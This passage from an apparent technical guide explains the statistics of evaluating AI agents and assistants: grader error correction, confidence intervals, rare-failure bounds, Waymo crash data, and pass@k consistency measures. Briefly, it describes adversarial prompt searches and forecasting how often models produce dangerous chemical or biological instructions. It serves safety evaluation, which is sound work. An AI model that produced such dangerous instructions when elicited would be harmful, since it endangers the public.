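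Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, even the original method is more precise than the correction formula when both use the same random sample of human-graded results. But Lee and colleagues point out that the original method can be biased if the human-graded sample has a different failure rate from the large set. The correction formula still works in that case, provided the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both sets. A team that can grade a random sample of current results should usually prefer PPI++, while one with only older labelled failures and successes needs the correction formula.

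### When the grader's error rates change

A grader's error rates may depend on which system it is grading. If the invented assistant and its grader use the same language model, both might misread the same policy clause, and the grader would mark the assistant's mistake as correct. A catch rate measured on another company's assistant would not reflect these shared errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' grades with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Two model graders marked biology answers from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with a single set of error rates put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind. The graders were much better at telling right answers from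 wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen, so one set of rates couldn't fit both models.

One grader, Gemma 4, marked its own predecessor too harshly. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a grader will favour related models, or that choosing a grader from another company will remove the bias. They have to label a sample of each system's results and measure the grader's error rates separately for each system. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the gap between them is small or differs between systems.

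The rates can also change when the company behind the grader updates the model. Suppose an update raises the invented grader's false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%. The observed failure rate would rise from 7.25% to about 9.2%, and the old correction would then give an estimate of 5.6%. The managers would think the assistant's failure rate had nearly doubled, although only the grader had changed.

To prevent this, the retailer should keep the grader on one version where possible, record the version with every result and keep the graded messages. When the version has to change, the team can run the new grader on the existing labelled messages and compute new rates without more human grading. The team should do the same when it changes the grader's instructions.

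### When the experts disagree

All these corrections treat the human grades as correct, and Lee and colleagues state that they assume experts agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. But experts often disagree, as when the software maintainers rejected human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted.

Even small human errors matter when failures are rare. If employees of the invented retailer caught every wrong message but marked 1% of the good ones as wrong, they would report a failure rate of about 4% instead of 3%. A second person could remove most of these false alarms by checking every message the first person marked as wrong, but wouldn't find failures the first person missed.

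Agreement statistics need care for the same reason. Two annotators in the study by Sediqin and colleagues agreed on the severity of 36 of 40 false claims (90%), but Cohen's kappa was only 0.29. Nearly all the claims belonged to one category, so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement. Kappa was low because there were too few claims in the other category to show whether the annotators could recognise them. In such cases it is best to report the counts and have the experts grade more examples of the rare category.

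A third expert or a clearer criterion can settle many disagreements. After changing a criterion, the team should regrade every case it affects, including those on which the experts agreed. But sometimes experts understand the criterion and the facts the same way and still reach different verdicts. A majority vote would then hide a real difference of opinion.

The evaluator can show the effect of such cases by reporting a range. Suppose two employees of the invented retailer each grade the same 500 messages. Both mark the same 12 as failures, and only one of them marks another 8 as failures. The failure rate in the sample is 2.4% if a failure requires both employees to agree and 4.0% if one is enough. If the retailer's limit is 5%, the sample meets it under either standard. If the limit is 3%, the managers have to choose a standard before they can say whether the assistant passed.

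## Estimating how often the system fails

Suppose employees of the invented retailer grade 400 randomly chosen refund requests and find 12 failures. The best single estimate of the failure rate is 12/400, or 3%, which would mean 300 wrong decisions a day. But another 400 requests from the same month might have contained 8 or 17 failures, so the managers also need to know how far the true rate could be from 3%.

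### From a count to an interval

If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate in n independent cases varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate r:

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

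[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For r = 0.03 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, or 172 to 517 wrong decisions a day. It extends further above 3% than below because the number of failures in a sample varies more when the true rate is higher, so a system that fails 5% of the time can plausibly produce only 12 failures.

The interval reflects only random variation in which requests were sampled, not the grader's errors or changes in what customers ask. A sample that over-represents some kinds of request needs weighting before the interval is calculated.

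### Why the usual formula is too confident

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), which relies on a normal approximation and uses the observed rate in place of the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it to AI developers when most of them published scores without error bars. For the invented retailer's 12 failures, the formula gives a range of 1.3% to 4.7%, so the managers would prepare for at most 467 wrong decisions a day instead of 517.

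The formula is less accurate in small samples. With one failure in 50 requests, it gives an interval of −1.9% to 5.9%, while the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 10.5%. With no failures, it gives 0% to 0%, even though 50 successes don't prove that the system never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 test sets of each size for every rate. With 100 questions per test set, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval performed well even in the smallest test sets, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally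 likely.

The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all success rates, and the usual interval does worse when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 3% and the evaluator tests 100 requests, the usual interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, compared with about 97% for Wilson. Nearly all of the misses happen when the system looks best, with one failure or none in the sample.

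Most of Miller's advice still holds. Evaluators should treat test cases as a sample from a larger population, publish the standard error and the number of cases, and account for related cases. Bowyer and colleagues also accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But thousands of cases may not be enough when failures are rare. With one failure in 5,000 cases, the approximation still gives a lower limit below zero.

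### How many cases to test

The table shows how the Wilson interval narrows if 3% of the hypothetical retailer's test requests fail.

| Requests tested | Failures | 95% interval | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 103 to 845 |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 172 to 517 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% | 227 to 396 |
| 6,400 | 192 | 2.6% to 3.4% | 261 to 345 |

Testing four times as many requests roughly halves the width of the interval. The number of requests needed depends on the decision. If the managers will launch only when they can rule out a failure rate above 5%, 12 failures in 400 requests would just miss the standard, while 48 in 1,600, the same 3% rate, would meet it comfortably.

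When failures are rare, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends more on the number of failures found than on the number of cases checked. The margin of error, as a share of the rate itself, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of failures. Twelve failures give a margin of about 57%, and 100 failures give about 20%. To find 100 failures, the retailer would need to check about 3,300 requests at a failure rate of 3%, or about a million at a rate of one in 10,000.

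### Related cases

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Suppose the retailer sells 40 brands, each with its own returns policy, and the 400 test cases consist of ten questions about each policy. If the assistant misreads one policy, it may get several of that policy's questions wrong, so the ten questions provide less information than ten questions about different policies.

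Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this situation. Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and call the scores s. Then

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − r)(sⱼ − r)]

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all pairs of different cases about the same policy, counting each pair in both orders. When two failures share a policy, they add a large positive term. The ordinary standard error for 12 failures in 400 is 0.85 percentage points, wherever the failures fall.

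| Where the 12 invented failures fall | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|
| One in each of 12 policies | 0.72 points |
| Three in each of 4 policies | 1.42 points |
| Six in each of 2 policies | 2.07 points |

The difference can be just as large on real tests. Miller found that an Anthropic model's clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, those questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was just 10% larger than the ordinary one.

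An evaluator can also estimate the loss before running the test. If each source supplies m cases, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten questions per policy and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 400 questions give about as much information as 108 independent ones. The interval for a 3% failure rate would then be about 1.1% to 8.2%.

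Qiu (2026) checked such predictions on real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One test used school maths problems built from templates, with the names and numbers changed in each version. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

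Clustered methods need many clusters to work well. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, raised coverage to only 85% with ten templates. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Ten sources provide too little information about how much sources differ, and a single source provides none. Qiu estimated the correlation from a separate pilot and widened the interval to match, which brought coverage of the average score to between 93% and 98%.

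Some sources matter less than others. In SWE-bench Verified, results for coding problems from the same software project are only weakly correlated, so 40 problems from two projects were worth about 26 random ones. The simplest protection is to use as many sources as possible. The invented retailer could draw one request per customer and spread the sample over a month, so that a single faulty batch of kettles does not dominate it. (Repeated trials of one test case are related too, and do not count as separate cases.)

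### When no failures appear

If 400 random requests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate comes from the earlier formula for a clean record, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which has a convenient shortcut. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 400 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 75 wrong decisions a day in the invented example. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 requests, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean cases. At five minutes each, checking them would take an employee 2,500 hours.

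The requirement rises if any failures appear:

| Failures found | Highest compatible rate, at 95% confidence | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The evaluator should choose the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the result looks good enough has more than a 5% chance of approving a system that is too unreliable. If the team repairs a failure halfway through, the count has to start again, since the earlier results came from a different system.

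Even a system that meets the standard will often fail this test. If the assistant's true failure rate were one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would have about a 22% chance of handling 30,000 requests without a failure. A team that wants a good chance of passing has to either build a much better system than the standard requires or plan a much larger test that allows a few failures.

Grading errors weaken the result further. If the grader catches only 80% of failures and finds none in 400 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.75% / 0.8, or about 0.94%.

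### Where random testing runs out

For the most serious failures, even 30,000 cases are far too few. Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software, where a common target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

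Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids such enormous amounts of testing. One proposed way to avoid it was to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by vote. If each program failed once in 1,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can assume this independence, and that confirming it at such low failure rates would again take too much testing. The same objection applies when a second AI model checks an AI system's output.

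Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by calculating how likely a system that has not failed in testing is to keep working without failure. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, a system that has passed n cases has a chance of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) of passing another n, which is only slightly more than half. Confidence about the next million requests, based on testing alone, therefore requires many more than a million tests without a failure. Knowledge of how the system works can justify more confidence, but only if that knowledge is correct.

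Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before their release.

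### Crash rates of driverless cars

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, has driven almost that far, though mostly while carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

The crash counts in this table follow from Waymo's published totals. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events. They treat the human rate as known because it is based on billions of miles of driving.

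| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate of serious crashes precisely, and the top of that interval is 14 times the bottom. But even the top is far below the human rate, so the data are enough to show that Waymo's cars have serious crashes less often than human drivers do. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a system beats a benchmark needs less data when the difference is large.

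The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough, even across all cities, to test for a difference in deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that total distance.

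The comparison has other limits. It covers surface streets but not freeways, and it combines every software version that Waymo has run without a driver, so the latest version could be better or worse than the average. Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" when it has not obtained the police report in time, so the count of serious crashes may rise. Waymo also adjusted the human injury rate upward to account for unreported crashes, but it did not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

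*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, supports the overall conclusion. IIHS researchers read the reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

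The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company. They identified 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company had published its mileage. An organisation that logs its AI system's failures but doesn't count how often people use the system cannot calculate a failure rate either.

### Searching where failures are likely

Most organisations cannot wait for hundreds of millions of trials, and they want to find dangerous failures before they occur in use. One alternative is to oversample the requests that are likely to go wrong, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the oversampling.

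Suppose the invented assistant pays strangers only when the name on the account differs from the name on the card, which happens in 1% of requests. An evaluator draws 2,000 such requests at random and finds 20 wrong payments. The general formula for the failure rate in real use is

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over failures of (chance of the request in real use / chance of choosing it for the test)

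Every request in this group was 100 times as likely to enter the test as to appear in real use, so each failure counts as 0.01 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.01 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 requests would have had about an 18% chance of containing at least one such failure.

This method, known as importance sampling, assumes that the evaluator knows both probabilities and that the test includes every kind of request that can fail. The 2,000 requests provide no information about the other 99% of traffic. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 requests in that traffic end in a payment to a stranger, the evaluator would need to test about 30,000 of them and find no such payment. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed to measure a known danger, but it cannot rule out dangers that the evaluator has not identified.

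Searches that optimise prompts to cause a failure usually don't provide such probabilities, so the evaluator cannot convert their results into a failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that these searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching among the wrong prompts.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

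Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, propose forecasting rare failures from tests in which none occur. The same request may get a safe answer on the first attempt and a harmful one on the thousandth. They call the chance of a harmful answer on any one attempt the request's elicitation probability, and study how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of requests increases.

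Suppose an evaluator measures this probability for 1,000 invented requests. The worst 1% of requests each have a probability of at least one in 100,000, or 10^−5, and the worst 0.1% at least one in 10,000, or 10^−4. Between these two thresholds, the exponent shrinks from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be 3.2 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 2.56 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about once in 360 attempts. The mathematics of extreme values gives some reason to expect this pattern. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities instead of using two points.

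The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast within it can still show whether a failure is likely to appear after launch.

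The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones and that the ten worst already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Attackers who adapt to the system would break the first assumption. The method also works only when failures happen with small, varying probabilities. If a system always fails on one unusual kind of request and never on anything else, as version A of the invented assistant does with gift cards, a test without that kind of request won't reveal the problem.

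Measuring the probabilities is also difficult. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence directly from its token probabilities. That method does not work for an agent whose failure takes many steps, so an evaluator would have to run each task a very large number of times.

### Counting near misses

Minor failures and near misses are more common than disasters, so evaluators can measure them sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) took this approach using 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators on board. That was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions.

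Estimating serious failures from minor ones requires assuming a stable ratio between them, and Waymo's later data show how wrong that assumption can be. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 was serious. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found a similar mismatch after 7.1 million miles, when Waymo's rate was 80% lower than the human rate for injury crashes but only 55% lower for police-reported ones. In both cases, an estimate based on the milder crashes would have overstated how often Waymo had the more serious ones. The estimate could easily be too low instead if developers fixed many small faults and left a dangerous one in place.

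Near misses are more informative when a known safeguard prevented the harm. Suppose the invented assistant orders 20 payments to strangers in 30,000 requests, or one in 1,500, and the fraud filter blocks all of them. The retailer then plants 300 more wrong payments in a test copy of the software, and the filter blocks those too. By the rule of three, the filter misses at most about 1% of such payments, so at most about one request in 150,000 would end with money going to a stranger. Showing this without testing the filter separately would have taken 450,000 requests in which no stranger received money.

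The calculation assumes that the planted payments are as hard to detect as the real ones. If the assistant's future mistakes are unusually convincing, the filter may miss far more than 1% of them. Butler and Finelli warned about this dependence.

### Limiting what the system may do

When no method can show that a failure is rare enough, the organisation can make it impossible or less harmful. Replit did this when it separated its agent's databases from live ones. The retailer could limit each refund to $100, allow payments only to the card the customer originally used, and stop all automatic refunds once the day's total reaches $50,000. The assistant might still make mistakes at an unknown rate, but these limits would cap the retailer's losses per refund and per day.

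These limits work only if the assistant cannot get around them. A fraudster could split a $500 claim into five requests, and an assistant with permission to edit customer records could change the card number before paying. The retailer therefore has to enforce the limits in the payment software, outside the assistant's control, and test them by attempting such payments. An ordinary program that compares an amount with $100 is much easier to check than a language model, because engineers can read its rules and test every boundary.

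## Measuring variation between runs and conditions

A failure rate of 3% could mean that the same 3% of requests fail every time, or that any request can fail occasionally. To find out which, an evaluator has to measure three sources of variation separately. The examples in this table come from the invented refund assistant.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same case, run again | Several trials from an identical starting state | The assistant grants the kettle refund four times and refuses it the fifth time |
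| The same request in other words or surroundings | Reworded requests, changed data formats, deliberate faults | It refuses when the customer writes "kettle bust, money back pls" |
| Different cases | Many different requests | It handles single items well and split payments badly |

The first two sources are easy to confuse. Suppose the invented assistant succeeds at a request in 90% of trials, whatever the wording. If a tester tries five rewordings once each, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails. The tester might blame the wording, although the original would have failed just as often. Running the original and the rewordings several times each avoids this mistake.

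### Turning off sampling randomness

Setting the temperature to zero does not make an agent repeatable, partly because of the rounding differences described earlier. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever possible, and outcomes still varied across five runs. They could not change the setting on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used the OSWorld benchmark to test agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. For three small open models, they set the temperature to zero and also removed rounding differences by using software whose results do not depend on which other requests the server is processing. With these settings, one of the models, OpenCUA, succeeded on 25.9% of its runs but completed only 18.0% of tasks on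 all three runs. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop, where a window that opens a moment late gives the agent a different screen to respond to.

Removing randomness did not reliably increase the share of tasks that agents completed on all three runs. That share rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. An agent that always behaves the same way can make the same mistake on every run.

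### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over repeated attempts at one task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With k = 1, both are simply the success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

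The evaluator does not know p and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of trials. If c of n trials succeeded, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain at least one success, or only successes.

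Suppose the invented assistant handles a split-payment request correctly in 6 of 10 trials. Those trials form 120 possible groups of three. Four groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or about 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or about 17%.

Calculating 0.6³ instead, which gives about 22%, overestimates pass^3 on average because it can count the same successful trial more than once, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The evaluator also has to calculate the measure for each task before averaging across tasks. Starting from the overall success rate can give a very different answer, as the next example shows.

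### Two systems with the same average

Both invented systems in this table succeed on 90% of their trials.

| Invented system | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks and never fails the others | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The first system is usually easier to manage, like the version of the invented refund assistant that failed only on gift cards. Its engineers can also reproduce each failure and look for the cause. But if nobody can recognise the failing tasks in advance, the system will keep failing the same customers however often they try.

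A customer who makes one request has a 10% chance of a wrong result with either system, so the second system's pass^5 of 59% does not mean that it fails more customers. The difference matters when the same task comes up repeatedly. If an agent had to prepare a report every weekday morning, the second system would get all five right in only 59% of weeks.

Retries can make the second system usable if there is a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones. A programmer whose AI tool writes five versions of a function can run thorough tests and keep one that passes. The extra attempts also have to be affordable and harmless. A refund assistant that pays the wrong person on its first attempt has done the damage before any retry, so pass@k would make it look much safer than it is. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that users expect to work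 every time.

Real agents are often a mixture of the two. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

Five runs are also too few to classify individual tasks with confidence. A task with a 90% success rate will pass all five runs 59% of the time and look stable. Measurements of variation are estimates from a sample, so they need error bars. Sediqin and colleagues found that 25% of the 87 tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs, but when they repeated the test with the same agent on 50 of those tasks, 46% did.

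### Variation between tasks and within tasks

Repeated trials give the evaluator more data, but ten trials of one task are less informative about the system's average performance than one trial of each of ten tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for how much less. It covers tasks drawn independently from a larger population, each run the same number of times:

variance of the average = (between-task variance + within-task variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

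The between-task variance measures how much true success rates differ across tasks, and the within-task variance comes from chance. One trial of a task with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging over several runs divides that by the number of runs. Averaging over tasks then divides the sum of the between-task and within-task variances by the number of tasks. Adding tasks therefore reduces the contribution of both variances to the variance of the average score, while adding runs reduces only the within-task contribution.

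In one simulated example, 20 tasks have success rates drawn uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, and each task runs 20 times. The average success rate is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of 34% to 63%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, about a third as large, and an interval of 43% to 53%.

Both calculations assume that the evaluator wants to know about tasks beyond the 20 tested. Sometimes the evaluator cares only about those 20, as when checking whether a system still handles a fixed set of past failures. Differences between tasks then add no uncertainty, because every task of interest is in the test, and the standard error falls to 0.020. More runs could make it arbitrarily small. When estimating performance on the wider population of tasks, even unlimited runs on the same 20 would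 leave a standard error of about 0.065.

### More tasks or more runs

Milletarì and Kundu leave test budgets to future work, but evaluators can already use their formula to plan them. If the total number of trials is fixed, the within-task part of the variance stays the same however the trials are divided, and only the number of tasks affects the rest. The table shows the expected standard error for 400 trials when success rates are spread evenly, as in their example.

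| Tasks | Runs per task | Expected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.035 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 |

(The 0.073 above comes from one random draw of 20 tasks, so it differs slightly from the last row.) If getting new tasks takes no effort or money, the best way to estimate an average is to run each task once.

New tasks usually do cost something, because somebody has to write and check them. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

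best number of runs per task = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of preparing a task / cost of a run)]

Sediqin and colleagues estimated a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With these estimates, the formula would give two or three runs per task if preparing a task cost as much as 20 runs, and one if it cost as much as a single run. Running each of their 87 tasks five times instead of once would reduce the standard error only from about 4.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Using the same total of 435 runs to test 435 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 2.1.

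One run per task cannot show how consistent the system is. The hypothetical retailer has many real requests, so it could run 400 of them once to estimate the failure rate, then run a random 50 of those another nine times each to see whether failures recur on the same requests. Tasks where a failure would be severe are also worth running more times, because an assistant with a good average could still sometimes delete the order records.

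### Rewordings and deliberate faults

Rabanser and colleagues measured the first two sources of variation for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after they excluded faulty ones, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning.

They ran each task five times and calculated an outcome consistency score. The score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same outcome, even if they all fail, and 0.04 if three of five succeed. With enough runs, the two invented systems with 90% average success would score 1 and 0.64.

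They also changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of hurried users, as in "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- The software around the agent changed the format of its data, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.
- One in five calls to a tool triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

For each kind of change, the robustness score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

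Outcome consistency was low across the models, including the newest. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order, and their use of computation varied widely, especially on GAIA. The overall reliability score also covers how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

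Many models did worse on reworded tasks but handled tool faults well, and most also handled changed formats well. But the fault test may have been too mild to show much. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent had to handle. An evaluator who expects long outages should simulate them.

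The robustness score is also biased downward because it is capped at 1, so a chance drop in accuracy lowers it but a chance rise cannot push it above 1. With only 26 tasks, a model unaffected by rewording could still look slightly fragile. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues note that another scaffold could give different results. They add that temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

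### What makes a desktop agent inconsistent

Rewording can change results because the original instructions were unclear. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues investigated this on OSWorld. Their strongest example of inconsistency is an agent built on GPT-5, which completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program would check, while trying not to give away the solution. In a separate test, they let the agent retry a failed task up to five times, telling it only that it had failed or giving it feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. The table shows the share of tasks completed on all three runs. For the two retry conditions, a run counts as successful if any of its attempts succeeds.

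| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, knowing only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions alone helped GPT-5 and Claude about as much as five retries did. Much of their inconsistency therefore came from differences between runs in how they interpreted the task. Retries helped Kimi far more than clearer instructions did.

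A deployed agent would probably see smaller gains. The clearer instructions and the feedback both drew on the grading program, and a real user may not know the criteria so precisely. The retries also depended on a perfect signal that the attempt had failed. Still, before replacing the model, a team can easily check whether the instructions for tasks with mixed results allow more than one reasonable interpretation. If they do, an agent that asks the user which one is meant could get some of the same benefit.

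Cosmetic changes to the desktop also reduced the share of tasks that Claude completed on all three runs, from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's drop, from 45.4% to 41.6%, was not statistically significant, and Kimi's result barely changed.

### Whether capability makes reliability measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues reject the objection that this work is unnecessary because reliability will follow as developers make models more capable. They argue that a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways.

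*Humanity's First Exam* offers newer evidence from 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an easy question and three close variants, for example with different names or a rearranged picture. The researchers ran every prompt six times and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

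Some of that drop occurs simply because every attempt has to succeed. A model that succeeded 97% of the time and failed at random would succeed on all 16 attempts only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the failures cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the invented system that always fails the same tasks, with a pass@4 of 97.9% and a pass^4 of 97.5% on single prompts. For the small model GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 85.4% and 60.9%, so it often failed prompts that it could also answer correctly.

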